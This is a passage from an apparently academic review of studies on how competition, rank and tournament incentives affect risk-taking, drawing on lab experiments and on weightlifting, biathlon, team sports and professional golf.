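Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, studied how the number of contestants affected risk-taking in a task where some risk was sensible and nobody saw anyone else's choices. Each of 178 participants chose how many of 100 boxes to collect. One box held a red chip, and each of the others held a green chip. The red chip destroyed all of a participant's green chips and cost them 50 units, so someone who collected 40 boxes had a 40% chance of failure. In some groups, the prize of 1,000 units went to whoever had the most green chips. In others, each green chip worked like a raffle ticket, so a small lead only slightly improved the chance of winning.

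| Version | Boxes collected: theory | Boxes collected: observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, raffle | 25 | 36 |
| Two players, most chips wins | 45 | 38 |
| Eight players, raffle | 38 | 35 |
| Eight players, most chips wins | 61 | 51 |

In theory, each change alone should increase risk, but participants took clearly more risk only when they had seven rivals and the player with the most chips won. They took too much risk in the mildest contest and too little in the fiercest one, as if they had noticed the direction of the incentive only when it was strong. They had nobody to copy, so they must have had their own reasons for taking more risk. The experiment does not show whether they worked out the odds or just felt that a harder contest called for bolder play.

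Participants collected about two more boxes after a round in which they had found the red chip, although a past failure did not change the odds. This suggests that they were not calculating carefully. The results for large groups are less certain than the number of participants suggests, because people in the same group affected one another's results and there were only six groups of eight in each version.

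### What contestants see of one another

Brookins and colleagues varied the pay and the information separately. They asked 400 students at Florida State University to predict whether most of 15 face-down cards were red or green. A student could turn over between 5 and 15 cards before each prediction, but only 100 cards in each block of the game. A student who turned over every card was always right but could make only seven predictions. One who turned over five cards at a time could make 20, but many would be wrong. Students gained a point for each correct prediction and lost a point for each wrong one. The number of predictions a student made therefore measures how much risk the student took.

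In the first block, every student earned $1.50 a point. In the second, some kept that rate and others competed in groups of five, where the top scorer earned $2.50 a point, the bottom scorer 50 cents and the other three $1.50. Between the blocks, each student saw their group's strategies, the scores, both or neither.

The effect of competition depended on what students saw about each other. Among students who saw no information about the others, those who competed made about 1.1 fewer predictions than those whose pay did not depend on rank. Competing students made about one more prediction when strategies, scores or both were visible. Both differences are modest, since a typical student made about 13 predictions.

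Brookins and colleagues suggest that people facing a hard task assume others find it easier and play safe for fear of finishing last, and that learning the others are no better removes this fear. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The evidence is also weaker for the surprising half of the result, which rests on two groups of 45 students and is significant only at the 10% level.

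Among students who competed and saw only scores, each extra point behind the top scorer was associated with about half a prediction more in the next block, and each extra point above the bottom scorer with almost as large an increase. Both responses make sense under this prize scheme, because a student far from last place can gamble for first with little risk of finishing last and earning 50 cents a point. Position had no such effect on students who were not competing.

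Students do not seem to have imitated their rivals' strategies. Those who saw only how many cards their rivals turned over did not move towards the group's average or its boldest member, and just 1% said they had copied anyone. In the Stavanger experiment, by contrast, students did respond to the winner's total. The difference is probably because students who saw a strategy without its result had no evidence that it worked.

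Taking more risk was not excessive in this task, because turning over five cards gave the highest expected score as well as the widest spread of scores. For students who cared only about average earnings, it was also the equilibrium choice under competition, so those who calculated perfectly would have played the same way in every version. The actual students fell far short of this, betting against the colour they had seen more of in a fifth of their predictions. Because pay depended on both score and rank, the experiment cannot show how students would have behaved in a pure tournament.

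### Rank without a prize

In all of these contests, a better rank brought more money. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, tested whether rank alone would have an effect on 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they saw a ranking, even if it didn't affect their pay. Students who were behind did so only when the ranking affected their pay.

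Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016), a draft with the same title and a smaller sample of 204 professionals, gives the details. Each professional began with €90, divided it between two assets over eight periods, and had a one-in-five chance of receiving the final sum. The safe asset earned 1.5% a period. The risky asset earned 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%, and participants could borrow to invest up to twice their wealth in it.

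Professionals who saw no ranking put an average of 88% of their wealth into the risky asset. Those who saw an anonymous ranking of their six-person group after each period invested an average of 104%, although the ranking did not affect their pay. The difference came mostly from people in the bottom three places, who invested between 116% and 120% when they could see the ranking, around 30 percentage points more than people in the same places who could not. Professionals in first place invested about 95% whether or not they saw it.

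In another version, the top three shared the whole group's final wealth and the bottom three received nothing. The average rose only to 111%, which did not differ significantly from the result with the unpaid table.

Because the table was anonymous, the professionals had no one to impress. Kirchler and colleagues conclude that the professionals wanted to think well of themselves. A later experiment, reported in *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019), announced the winners or losers publicly. This made little difference to professionals, since those who were behind were already taking more risk.

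The table listed everyone's wealth as well as their place, so professionals may have reacted to how much others had made rather than to their rank. The risky asset also had the higher average return, so the experiment does not show that they would accept a gamble that was bad on average just to move up a table.

Students may also care about rank even when it doesn't affect their pay. Brookins and colleagues describe an experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler in which students saw their relative positions and chose among assets with different skewness. Those who were behind preferred assets with a small chance of a large gain, while those who were ahead preferred assets that usually did well and occasionally did very badly, a difference that a simple measure of risk would miss. They had these preferences whether or not their pay depended on rank.

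### Separating calculation from other motives

Calculation best explains the direction of behaviour. Trailing students in the investment contest bet more than leaders, and the students who predicted card colours reacted to the gaps in score that affected their pay. In the version of Embrey and colleagues' experiment with moderate losses, students gambled about as often alone as in the contest. But their final numbers were negatively skewed only in the contest, with many small gains and a few heavy losses, which is how someone should play to beat an opponent. Simply enjoying gambling would not produce that difference.

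Competition may reduce gambling when the odds are bad enough. In the version with the steepest losses, students kept gambling in 26% of contests but 36% of solitary games, though this difference was not statistically significant overall.

Imitation matters mainly where people can see others succeed. In Stavanger, students followed the winner's total. In Embrey and colleagues' moderate version, students were more likely to stop at once if their last opponent had done well by being cautious and finished on the starting number, and less likely if the opponent had finished above it.

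The most natural explanation for why students bet in the first round of *No guts, no glory*, before they had seen anyone win, is that they held a mistaken belief. They seem to have been mistaken about what wins contests rather than about their own ability, which played no part in a lottery. Overconfidence about ability might in any case make contestants cautious, as in Jacober and Santos-Pinto's model.

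Outside a laboratory, concern for rank is the hardest motive to distinguish from a calculated attempt to win a prize, because both lead trailing contestants to take more risk. Someone who saw only the professionals' investments would see those near the bottom of the ranking taking more risk to move up, and could easily conclude that there was a prize for finishing first.

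## Weightlifting, biathlon and other sports

Outside the laboratory, researchers often see only a contestant's results, which depend on ability, effort and nerves as well as on how much risk the contestant chose. Genakos and Pagliero mention a study of chicken farmers in which the better farmers had steadier results. Those farmers may have chosen safer methods, or they may have been better at preventing bad batches. Similarly, if a tennis player who is ahead starts to miss, researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether the player tried bolder shots, stopped concentrating or became anxious.

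A few sports avoid much of this problem because officials record the contestants' choices separately from the outcomes. A weightlifter has to name a weight before attempting it, so researchers can study the choice whether or not the lift succeeds.

### Weightlifters' announcements

Genakos and Pagliero used records of 41,550 attempts by 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each lifter has three attempts at the snatch, which lifts the bar overhead in one movement, and then three at the clean and jerk, which lifts it overhead in two. The final score is the sum of the lifter's best successful snatch and best successful clean and jerk.

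| | Snatch 1 | Snatch 2 | Snatch 3 | Clean and jerk 1 | Clean and jerk 2 | Clean and jerk 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight announced (kg) | 122.4 | 126.0 | 128.0 | 150.6 | 154.8 | 156.8 |
| Attempts that succeed | 73% | 57% | 40% | 81% | 56% | 32% |

The rules limit the weights a lifter can choose. After a success, the next weight must be at least 1 kg heavier, and after a failure the lifter may repeat the weight or raise it but not lower it. Genakos and Pagliero therefore compare announced weights after allowing for the previous weight and whether the lifter managed it.

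The analysis also has to allow for ability. Strong lifters tend to rank high and lift heavy weights, so a simple comparison between leaders and everyone else could not separate strength from boldness. Genakos and Pagliero therefore give each athlete a separate baseline for each competition, a technique economists call fixed effects. This compares a lifter in second place after one attempt with the same lifter in sixth place after another attempt at the same event. Anything that stays constant during the competition, such as the lifter's training or the value of a medal, cannot affect the comparison. The method works well here because ranks change so much within a competition.

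The next table shows how much more weight a lifter announces at each rank than the same lifter would when leading.

| Interim rank | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight (kg) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

These figures probably understate the effect. A lifter makes only a few attempts, so one unusually bold choice or lucky lift early on changes both the baseline and the later ranks. To correct for this, Genakos and Pagliero study the changes from one attempt to the next and use the lifter's earlier ranks and weights to predict them. With this correction, a lifter announces at least 1.8 kg more when in sixth place than when leading, which is more than half the usual increase of about 3 kg between attempts. Below sixth place, the announced weights fall, returning to the leader's level between 11th and 15th place.

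The increases between ranks are largest where the prizes change most. When each rank is estimated separately, the largest increases are 0.40 kg between first and second place and 0.24 kg between third and fourth. A leader cannot move up, and a lifter in third place has a medal to lose, unlike one in fourth. The increase between third and fourth would be harder to explain if lifters took risks only because they disliked being behind.

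Distance from rivals matters as well as rank. Most lifters have close rivals both above and below them. Lifters who are close to the rival above but well clear of the one below announce about 1.2 kg more than this group, and those in the opposite position announce about 1.2 kg less. A failed lift uses up one of only a few attempts, so the decline after sixth place fits the earlier argument that a gamble with a fixed cost is worth most at middle distances.

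The extra risk is modest. Genakos and Pagliero estimate that each additional kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so 1.8 kg lowers it by about two. The extra weight may not even reduce a lifter's average score. Suppose a lifter has already snatched 125 kg and has a 40% chance of lifting 128 kg. Success would add 3 kg, so the attempt is worth 1.2 kg on average. At 130 kg the chance would be about 38%, and the attempt would be worth 1.9 kg. The calculation is different for a lifter who has no successful snatch to fall back on, and the chance of success probably drops faster than estimated near a lifter's limit. Even so, a heavier announcement is better evidence that a lifter wants a wider spread of possible scores than that the lifter has accepted a lower average.

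### Why leading lifters fail more often

Genakos and Pagliero also looked at how often lifters succeed at a given weight. Success shows no clear link with rank when the comparison only partly adjusts for ability, because higher-ranked lifters are stronger. When each lifter's attempts are compared only with their others in the same competition, the lifter is about 20 percentage points more likely to succeed from sixth place than from first.

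Part of this difference comes from the method. Suppose a lifter succeeds in three of six attempts. Each success tends to improve the lifter's rank and leaves only two successes among the other five attempts. Attempts from a better rank will therefore look worse than the lifter's average even if rank has no effect on performance. After correcting for this, Genakos and Pagliero still find a difference of at least ten percentage points.

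They think the most likely cause is pressure. Leaders have the most to gain from a successful lift, so they are unlikely to be trying less hard. Tiredness does not seem to explain the difference, since allowing for the total weight a lifter has already attempted hardly changes it. Leaving out the last attempt does not change the result, which suggests that the cause is not lifters relaxing once their place is secure.

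Other comparisons support this interpretation. At a given weight, lifters succeed about 13 percentage points less often at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships. Among athletes who competed at both levels in the same year, the gap is about nine percentage points. Lifters also fail more often when many rivals have similar scores, and coaches told Genakos and Pagliero that athletes usually perform better in training than in competition. They found similar results in competitive diving, which depends more on agility than on strength.

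Genakos and Pagliero also found that lifters competing in their own country succeeded 7 to 10 percentage points more often at a given weight. This fits less well with pressure as the explanation, because a home crowd presumably adds to it, though familiar surroundings and less travel may more than make up for that. Pressure is still the most plausible explanation, but Genakos and Pagliero reached it by ruling out others and did not measure it directly.

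Rank affects success much more than the extra weight does. Leaders choose lighter weights than they would if they were a few places behind, but someone who saw only which lifts failed could easily conclude that leaders take the greatest risks.

### Biathletes who ski faster before shooting

Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, study the risk of working faster and making more mistakes. In their model, a contestant's result is

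y = p + s − m,

where p is the starting position, s is speed and m is the cost of mistakes. Each extra unit of speed adds one unit to the average cost of mistakes, so the average result stays the same while the spread widens. Mistakes usually cost less than the speed gains, but occasionally they cost much more.

In the simplest version of the model, a contestant who goes slowly enough to avoid all mistakes always gets the average result. A faster rival who starts level beats that result 63% of the time. The careful contestant therefore wins 37% of the time against one faster rival, but only about 2% of the time against four. If all five took the same risk, each would win 20% of the time.

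The model predicts that trailing contestants always work faster than they would without a prize to win, while leaders may speed up or slow down. Contestants take more risk when there are more rivals and when the gap between leaders and followers is smaller, although for leaders this is certain only if the gap is already small.

Gürtler and colleagues tested these predictions in biathlon, which combines cross-country skiing with rifle shooting. They studied 130 World Cup races between 2016 and 2022 in which the first athlete across the line wins. Athletes ski five laps and shoot at five targets after each of the first four, and each miss adds a penalty loop of 150 metres. Skiing fast just before shooting saves time but makes it harder to hold the rifle steady, so the researchers measured risk by how fast athletes skied the last section before the final shooting.

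Having one rival no more than five seconds ahead made an athlete ski this section about 0.2 standard deviations faster than having none, and having two made the athlete about 0.35 standard deviations faster. A rival no more than five seconds behind had a much smaller effect, about 0.05. Athletes also skied faster the closer the next rival was, and this effect was also larger for a rival ahead. These estimates control for the athlete's rank and for their skiing and shooting earlier in the race.

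Athletes might also ski faster near others because they can shelter from the wind or follow someone else's pace. To test this, Gürtler and colleagues looked at sprint races, in which athletes start 30 seconds apart and race against the clock. Other skiers nearby had no significant effect in these races, which suggests that competition for places matters.

It is less clear that the athletes were taking more risk rather than just trying harder. Gürtler and colleagues estimate that skiing the last section one standard deviation faster leads to 6% more misses. In the men's mass start at the 2017 World Championships, one standard deviation was 2.9 seconds. The men missed 0.63 targets on average in the final shooting, and each miss added about 29 seconds to their time. Skiing that much faster would save 2.9 seconds and lead to about 0.04 more misses, which would add only about 1.1 seconds.

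On these figures, faster skiing improves the average result, whereas the model assumes that it leaves the average unchanged. The true harm from faster skiing may be greater, because it could tire athletes for the last lap. Athletes having a good day may also both ski faster and shoot better, which would hide some of the harm to their shooting. But the results are also consistent with athletes trying harder when rivals are close. In any case, the added risk is small, as an athlete with one rival close ahead would miss about one extra shot in every 130 visits to the range.

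Gürtler and colleagues also surveyed biathletes about their willingness to take risks and received 111 valid answers. Athletes who described themselves as bold responded to nearby rivals much as cautious ones did, so the athletes' situation seems to explain the response better than their temperament. The researchers report that bolder athletes skied faster in general, but this finding is doubtful because their calculation already allowed for each athlete's usual speed in a season, which should leave nothing for a fixed attitude to explain.

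### What losing teams do

As in weightlifting, contestants in team sports mostly choose more risk when they are behind. Grund and Gürtler (2005), in *An Empirical Study on Risk Taking in Tournaments*, examined all 306 matches in the 2003–04 season of Germany's top soccer division. A defeat earns no points whatever the margin, a draw earns one and a win earns three. Of the 1,682 substitutions, 24% replaced a player with a more attacking one and 21% with a more defensive one. Coaches were more likely to bring on a more attacking player when their team was behind, and a more defensive one when it was ahead.

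Handball coaches can replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker at any time and as often as they like, which leaves the net empty, as in hockey. Researchers can therefore observe many more choices than in soccer, where coaches could make only three substitutions in a match. *Risk-taking in contests with heterogeneous players and intermediate Information* (Neuberg and Thiem, 2022) studied 611 matches in the German league and found that both underdogs and trailing teams used the extra attacker more.

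For most of the match, trailing underdogs took more risk than trailing favourites, but near the end the favourites took more. A favourite that is behind early can still expect to catch up by ordinary play, so it has more reason than an underdog to put off taking risks.

Basketball teams can take risks by attempting three-point shots. *Gender Differences in Risk-Taking* (Böheim, Freudenthaler and Lackner, 2016) compared men's teams in the NBA with women's teams in the WNBA. Late in a game, when a successful gamble could win it, men's teams took more risk and women's teams took less. The men did not take more risk when failure would have knocked them out of the tournament.

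The simple theory does not predict this last result, because the strategy with the best chance of winning is the same however much is at stake. Pressure may therefore have made the men too cautious. The difference between men and women is harder to generalise, since Gürtler and colleagues found no significant difference in biathlon.

Lee (2004), in *Prize and Risk-Taking Strategy in Tournaments*, found that professional poker players on the World Poker Tour, a televised series of tournaments, took more risk when they could win a lot of money and had little to lose. They responded more strongly to possible losses than to possible gains. Lee measured risk by how much the players' payoffs varied, which is less direct evidence than a record of their choices.

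The main exception comes from soccer ties in which two teams play one match at each team's ground and the team with the higher combined score advances. In *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013) studied 573 of these ties in European club competitions, in which a random draw decided who played at home first. The home team won 53% of first matches and lost 21%, so the team that played at home second was often behind when the second match began.

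If trailing teams took more risk in second matches, those matches should have had more goals and fewer draws than first matches. They had slightly more goals (an average of 2.70, compared with 2.48), but about the same share of draws. The number of goals also did not depend on how far behind a team was. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach conclude that trailing teams took hardly any extra risk.

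They argue that this happens because the two teams' risks are highly correlated, so the team at home first expects its opponent to gamble later and takes equal risk in the first match. This is unconvincing because copying an opponent's gamble protects a lead only when the two gambles tend to succeed or fail together, and the results of attacking formations in matches a week or more apart have very little correlation.

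A simpler explanation is that goals are a poor measure of risk. If the trailing team attacks more and the leading team defends more, the total number of goals may stay the same even though both teams have changed tactics. The result therefore does not contradict the evidence from substitutions, which shows what coaches chose.

### Whether the extra risk helped

It is harder to tell whether these gambles improved a team's chances. Grund and Gürtler found that teams whose substitutions were, on balance, more attacking did worse in both goals and points from their first substitution to the end of the match. They suggest that coaches overestimate the benefits of attacking.

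A worse score may cause attacking substitutions rather than result from them. Suppose a coach makes an ordinary substitution at 0–0, the team concedes a goal, and the coach then brings on two forwards. Grund and Gürtler's method would count this as an attacking team whose position got worse, although the team conceded before the forwards came on. Their result therefore does not establish that attacking substitutions do harm.

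The same difficulty affects the study of NBA teams by Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann, who concluded that extra three-point attempts helped only teams that were far behind. A team may take more long shots because its opponent is defending well near the basket, and it might have lost anyway.

*Live by the Three, Die by the Three?*, an analysis of four years of NBA play, tests for risk-taking by comparing success rates on three-point and two-point shots. A team that wants only to maximize its average score should be indifferent between a three-point shot that succeeds a third of the time and a two-point shot that succeeds half the time. A team trailing late in a game should accept three-point shots with a lower chance of success, because it wants a wider spread of possible scores. Its success rate on three-point shots should therefore fall relative to its success rate on two-point shots.

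Trailing basketball teams followed this pattern, but leading teams did not. They should have become less cautious as their lead shrank, but they became more cautious. Leading weightlifters fail more often at the weights they choose, while leading basketball teams seem to choose the wrong level of risk.

The test uses the quality of shots rather than match results, so it is probably better evidence about the teams' decisions. It does not prove that every trailing team chose well, because a team could strike the right balance on average and still start gambling too early in some matches.

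In handball, Neuberg and Thiem found that taking more risk over a whole match helped underdogs, while favourites that did so lost more matches. Near the end, only trailing favourites benefited. The result may overstate the harm to favourites, because a favourite that keeps removing its goalkeeper is often already playing badly. But the theory also predicts such harm, since a stronger team usually has less to gain from luck.

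Asness and Brown avoided much of this problem in hockey by working from scoring rates instead of asking whether teams that removed their goalie went on to win.

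## Golf: match play, par fives and the cut

Golfers often choose between a safe shot and a bold one. If a pond lies in front of the green, the closely mown area around the hole, a player can try to hit the ball over the water or stop short and cross it with the next shot. Since 2002, the PGA Tour, which runs the leading men's tournaments in the United States, has measured where each shot finishes. On some holes its records also show whether a player tried the bold shot, which gives researchers a measure of chosen risk similar to the weight a weightlifter announces before a lift.

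### Stroke play, match play and the cut

A round of golf has 18 holes. Each hole has a par of three, four or five, roughly the number of strokes a professional needs to finish it. A score of one under par is a birdie, two under is an eagle and one over is a bogey.

In stroke play, the usual format, about 150 professionals play four rounds on four consecutive days, and the lowest total wins. Par has no effect on the result. After two rounds, most tournaments make a cut, keeping the best 70 players and anyone tied with them and sending the others home without prize money. The prizes for those who make the cut are highly convex. The winner typically takes 18% of the prize fund, while the player in last place gets about 0.2%, or $12,000 from a fund of $6 million.

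In match play, two golfers compete hole by hole. Whoever takes fewer strokes wins the hole, and if they take the same number, they halve it. The player who wins more holes wins the match. A player who hits two balls into the water and takes nine strokes loses only one hole, the same as a player who loses a hole by missing a short putt.

Match play in a knockout tournament comes closest to the two-person theory. Each player has one opponent, knows the exact state of the match before every shot, and is eliminated by a loss of any size.

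Suppose ordinary play wins 25% of holes, loses 25% and halves 50%, while bold play wins 40%, loses 50% and halves 10%. The opponent always chooses ordinary play, and players who are level at the end have equal chances in extra holes. The table shows a player's chance of winning the match with each choice on the next hole, if they make the better choice on every hole after that.

| State of the match | Ordinary play | Bold play |
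|---|---|---|
| One hole ahead, one to play | 87.5% | 75% |
| Level, one to play | 50% | 45% |
| One hole behind, one to play | 12.5% | 20% |
| One hole behind, two to play | 22.5% | 22% |
| Two holes behind, two to play | 5% | 8% |

In match play, a player who is one hole behind with two left should play the first of them normally, because halving it still leaves a chance to draw level on the last. A player who is still one behind at the last hole should play it boldly. A player who is two behind with two left should play both boldly, because halving either one loses the match.

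### Evidence from professional matches

Ozbeklik and Smith (2017), in *Risk taking in competition*, examined 579 professional matches between 2003 and 2013. Their data cover more than 18,000 holes, apparently counting each hole once for each player. They tested whether risk-taking depended on the state of the match, the number of holes left, the difference in the players' ability and the difficulty of the hole.

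The results match the theory well, according to the summary in Dambaur's *Culture as a Determinant of Individuals’ Risk-Taking Behavior* (2020). Players took more risk when they were behind or weaker than their opponents. Trailing players took more risk when the deficit was larger and nearer the end of the match, while leaders generally played more safely.

How much this proves depends on how Ozbeklik and Smith measured risk. Pinder, Easton and Stern, in *Documenting the functional form of dynamic risk-taking behaviour*, describe two measures: the number of holes the trailing player conceded, and how widely a player's scores varied relative to par. Adams and Waddell (2017), in *Performance and Risk Taking under Threat of Elimination*, object that variation in scores measures how play turned out rather than what the player chose.

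As with the chicken farmers, a wider spread among weaker players may reflect less skill rather than more risk. The same objection applies to the comparison between leaders and trailing players, because a golfer who is playing erratically that day is likely to fall behind. A player may concede a hole after a failed gamble or after an ordinary mistake. The rise in risk towards the end of a match is more convincing evidence, because a difference in skill would be present from the first hole.

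Pinder and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,207 one-day cricket matches. Teams batting second took more risk when they fell behind the score they needed at that stage, especially when they had few resources left. Pinder and colleagues also inferred risk from the variation in results.

### Going for the green near the cut

In *Risk taking in tournaments*, an early test of the theory, Melton and Zorn (2000) used PGA Tour data and found that golfers' behaviour was consistent with it. Later researchers used records of individual shots, which let them study particular decisions.

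Golfers face one such decision on par fives. A player normally reaches the green in three shots and then takes two putts, but a long hitter can try to reach it in two. Getting there in two gives a good chance of a birdie or an eagle, but a missed shot may end in water or sand.

McFall and Rotthoff (2020), in *Risk-taking dynamics in tournaments*, studied these second shots over ten years of professional tournaments. They found that golfers handled the risk much as people do in other uncertain situations. Golfers changed their strategies during a tournament, especially when they were playing relatively well early and when the cut was near. Players above the cut score made meaningfully different choices from those below it. The presence of Tiger Woods, the dominant golfer of the time, also affected how willing other players were to gamble.

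According to Adams and Waddell, an earlier version of this work showed that golfers took *more* risk when they faced a superstar, as the theory predicts for underdogs. This result also suggests another explanation for the economist Jennifer Brown's earlier finding that other golfers played worse when superstars took part. Brown's explanation was about effort, but golfers' average scores would also be worse if they more often tried bold shots with poor average results.

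In that earlier version, a golfer counted as taking a risk if the ball was near the green one shot sooner than par implied. Adams and Waddell point out that this measure may confuse risk-taking with ability, since a powerful player can get there without taking extra risk.

Adams and Waddell had a better measure, because the PGA Tour records whether players on certain par fours and par fives tried to reach the green early and whether the ball got there. They used about 445,000 of these decisions from the first two rounds of 526 tournaments between 2002 and 2016. They calculated where the cut would have fallen after every hole, then compared each golfer's choices when he was outside that line with his choices when he was inside it during the same tournament.

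Golfers went for the green about 50% of the time. Being outside the cut line raised that rate by 2.7 percentage points. Each further stroke behind added about one more percentage point, but this per-stroke increase almost disappears when the comparison covers a player's whole year instead of a single tournament.

A golfer plays about seven of these holes in two rounds, so an increase of 2.7 percentage points amounts to about one extra bold shot every five tournaments. The direction of the effect fits the theory, but the effect is small.

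Golfers outside the line also scored better, by 0.05 strokes a hole, or about 1.8 strokes over two rounds. More than half of this improvement came from putting, which Adams and Waddell think offers little scope for taking risks. Even if every extra bold shot had saved a whole stroke, they would together explain only about a tenth of the total improvement. Adams and Waddell attribute 23% of the improvement on the recorded holes to risk-taking, but they base this figure on a rise in the success rate of bold shots, which could equally come from better concentration.

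The improvement in scores is also less certain than the change in choices. Adams and Waddell find it clearly only when they compare a golfer's holes within one tournament. That comparison has a bias like the one in the weightlifters' success rates, because bad holes push a golfer outside the cut line and make the remaining holes look better. When they compare a golfer's holes across a whole year, being outside the line has almost no effect on scores, but it still raises the rate of bold shots by 2.2 percentage points.

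The response came mainly from lesser players. Golfers outside the world rankings went for the green 2.9 percentage points more often when they were outside the cut line. For the top 100, the difference was 0.6 points and not statistically significant. Adams and Waddell suggest that experienced players are more comfortable with their usual style. Top players may also expect to make the cut by ordinary play, just as handball favourites who fall behind early may expect to recover that way.

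### The leaderboard on the closing holes

In *Risk management with tournament incentives*, Balsdon (2013) studied the PGA Tour's 2003 to 2012 seasons. On average, golfers measurably adjusted their risk around the cut line, but on the closing holes they responded much less, if at all, to their position on the leaderboard. Tournament theory might seem to predict the strongest response among golfers chasing the leader at the end, because the largest differences between neighbouring prizes are at the top.

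Part of the explanation may be that golfers near the top have more to lose. A golfer who is going to miss the cut loses no more money by missing it by ten strokes than by one. But suppose first place pays $900,000, second $540,000 and fifth $200,000, and a golfer who can secure second is considering a bold shot that will lead to either first or fifth. If the golfer cares about average earnings, the shot is worthwhile only if it wins the tournament at least 49% of the time. Many golfers who are behind on the closing holes may therefore have good reason to play safe.

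This argument does not fully explain Balsdon's result, since some golfers must have had a gamble worth taking. Balsdon also found that some elite players responded more than others, so a few may calculate well even if the average player does not. The weak response of the top 100 in Adams and Waddell's study is also an average, so it is compatible with this.

### Loss aversion as a rival explanation

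Golfers who are behind may gamble because they dislike being behind, even when the gamble doesn't improve their chance of winning. In prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point. People feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, a pattern called loss aversion. They also tend to take risks when they face losses and avoid them when they face gains.

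Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, tested this with par as the reference point. Let x be the number of strokes by which a golfer beats par on a hole. In their simplest model, the golfer values this result at

x if x is zero or more, and λx if x is below zero,

where λ is greater than 1 for a loss-averse golfer. With λ = 2, holing a putt for birdie instead of settling for par adds 1 to this value, while holing a putt for par instead of taking a bogey adds 2. Each putt saves exactly one stroke, but the golfer will try harder on the putt for par.

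Pope and Schweitzer analysed 2.5 million putts that 421 professionals hit between 2004 and 2009. The golfers holed par putts more often than birdie putts from the same distance.

| Comparison | Extra success on par putts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Same golfer, allowing for earlier putts on the green | 2.6 |
| Also the same score in the tournament if the putt goes in | 3.0 |
| Starting points within one inch of each other on the same hole and day | 4.5 |
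| First round | 3.8 |
| Fourth round | 2.1 |

Golfers often attempt a par putt after missing a birdie putt, so they have already seen how the green slopes. Allowing for earlier putts reduced the difference between par and birdie putts but did not remove it. Golfers may also learn about the green by watching their approach shot land. When Pope and Schweitzer looked only at putts after very long approach shots, from which a golfer learns less, the difference fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 points. It was still statistically significant, but loss aversion may account for much less than the larger figures suggest.

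Golfers also played birdie putts more cautiously than par putts. A firmly hit putt is more likely to reach the hole but leaves a longer return putt if it misses. Among missed putts from more than 22 feet, those for birdie travelled about 1.6 inches less than those for par and were 1.9 percentage points more likely to stop short. This caution made the next putt slightly easier, but the gain was far too small to make up for the missed birdie putts. Caution cannot be the only cause of the misses, because golfers also missed more birdie putts to the left and right.

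Lee (2026), in *Loss Aversion and Learning in Professional Golf Putting*, found the same pattern in 104,281 putts from the 2020 season of the Korean men's tour. From ten feet, golfers holed 46% of par putts and 27% of birdie putts, and they were more likely to hit par putts hard enough to reach the hole. The 19-point gap is too large to attribute mainly to loss aversion. Most birdie putts were first putts on the green, while many par putts were second putts, and Lee finds that golfers hole second putts more often than first putts from the same distance.

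Changing a hole's par gives a cleaner test. Elmore and Urbaczewski (2019), in *Loss Aversion in Professional Golf*, studied US Open holes that the organisers had changed from par five to par four without substantially redesigning them. Lee reports that golfers' performance responded to the new par. A golfer who cared only about total strokes would have had no reason to play these holes differently.

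Amateurs show a similar attitude to risk even outside a contest. In *A Birdie in the Hand* (2012), more than 2,100 recreational golfers chose between courses of action, and they accepted more risk when facing a likely bogey than a par or a birdie. The study recorded what golfers said they would do, not what they did on a course.

### Putting when an opponent is ahead

In match play, the opponent's score can replace par as the reference point. In *Behavioral Biases in Competition*, Metz studied putting in PGA Tour match play, considering both the current hole and the whole match. Metz found that golfers performed better when they were losing and concluded that loss aversion was substantial.

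But a golfer who wants only to win the match might also hole more putts when behind. Suppose the opponent has finished a hole in four strokes. A golfer putting for a four will halve the hole if the ball goes in and lose it otherwise, so it doesn't matter how far a miss rolls past, and the golfer can hit the ball firmly. A golfer putting for a three will win the hole if the ball goes in, but after a miss must make the next putt to halve it. That golfer should hit the first putt more gently and will therefore hole it less often.

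Wajge and Stauffer (2023), in *Should Sports Professionals Consider Their Adversary's Strategy?*, calculated how much golfers could gain from such adjustments. They used the putting records of individual professionals and a formula for when a moving ball drops. If the ball passes at a distance δ from the centre of a hole of radius R, it drops when its speed in metres a second is below

1.63 × (1 − (δ/R)²).

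A ball that crosses the centre of the hole can travel at up to 1.63 metres a second and still drop in, but one that passes halfway between the centre and the edge must be slower than 1.22. A golfer who hits harder is less likely to leave the ball short but has to aim more accurately.

Wajge and Stauffer found that considering the opponent helped in some situations, but the overall benefit was modest. This supports the usual advice to golfers to play their own game, at least on the green. It also makes calculation a less likely explanation for a large improvement in putting by losing players. The comparison with Metz is rough, because Wajge and Stauffer modelled flat greens and the result of a single hole, while Metz also looked at the state of the match.

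The two explanations would be easier to separate on very short putts. A miss from three feet rarely leaves a difficult return putt, so a golfer has little to gain by hitting the ball harder when behind. If golfers who were behind still holed more of these putts, that would suggest greater concentration. If the difference appeared only on longer putts, and the misses ran further past the hole, that would suggest calculation.

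### Telling the explanations apart

There is strong evidence that par matters to golfers, because the effect remains when a successful putt would leave them with the same tournament score. But the evidence is mostly about putting accuracy. The change in risk amounts to an inch or two of distance on long putts, so an aversion to bogeys does not by itself explain why trailing golfers attempt bold shots more often.

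Researchers can use the cut to compare the effects of par and tournament position on risk-taking. If the cut falls at three under par, a golfer at one under is ahead of par but set to miss the cut. Tournament theory predicts that this golfer will take more risk, while aversion to scoring worse than par predicts caution. Adams and Waddell measured golfers' positions against the cut line, which favours the tournament explanation, but they did not separately analyse the tournaments in which the two predictions conflict.

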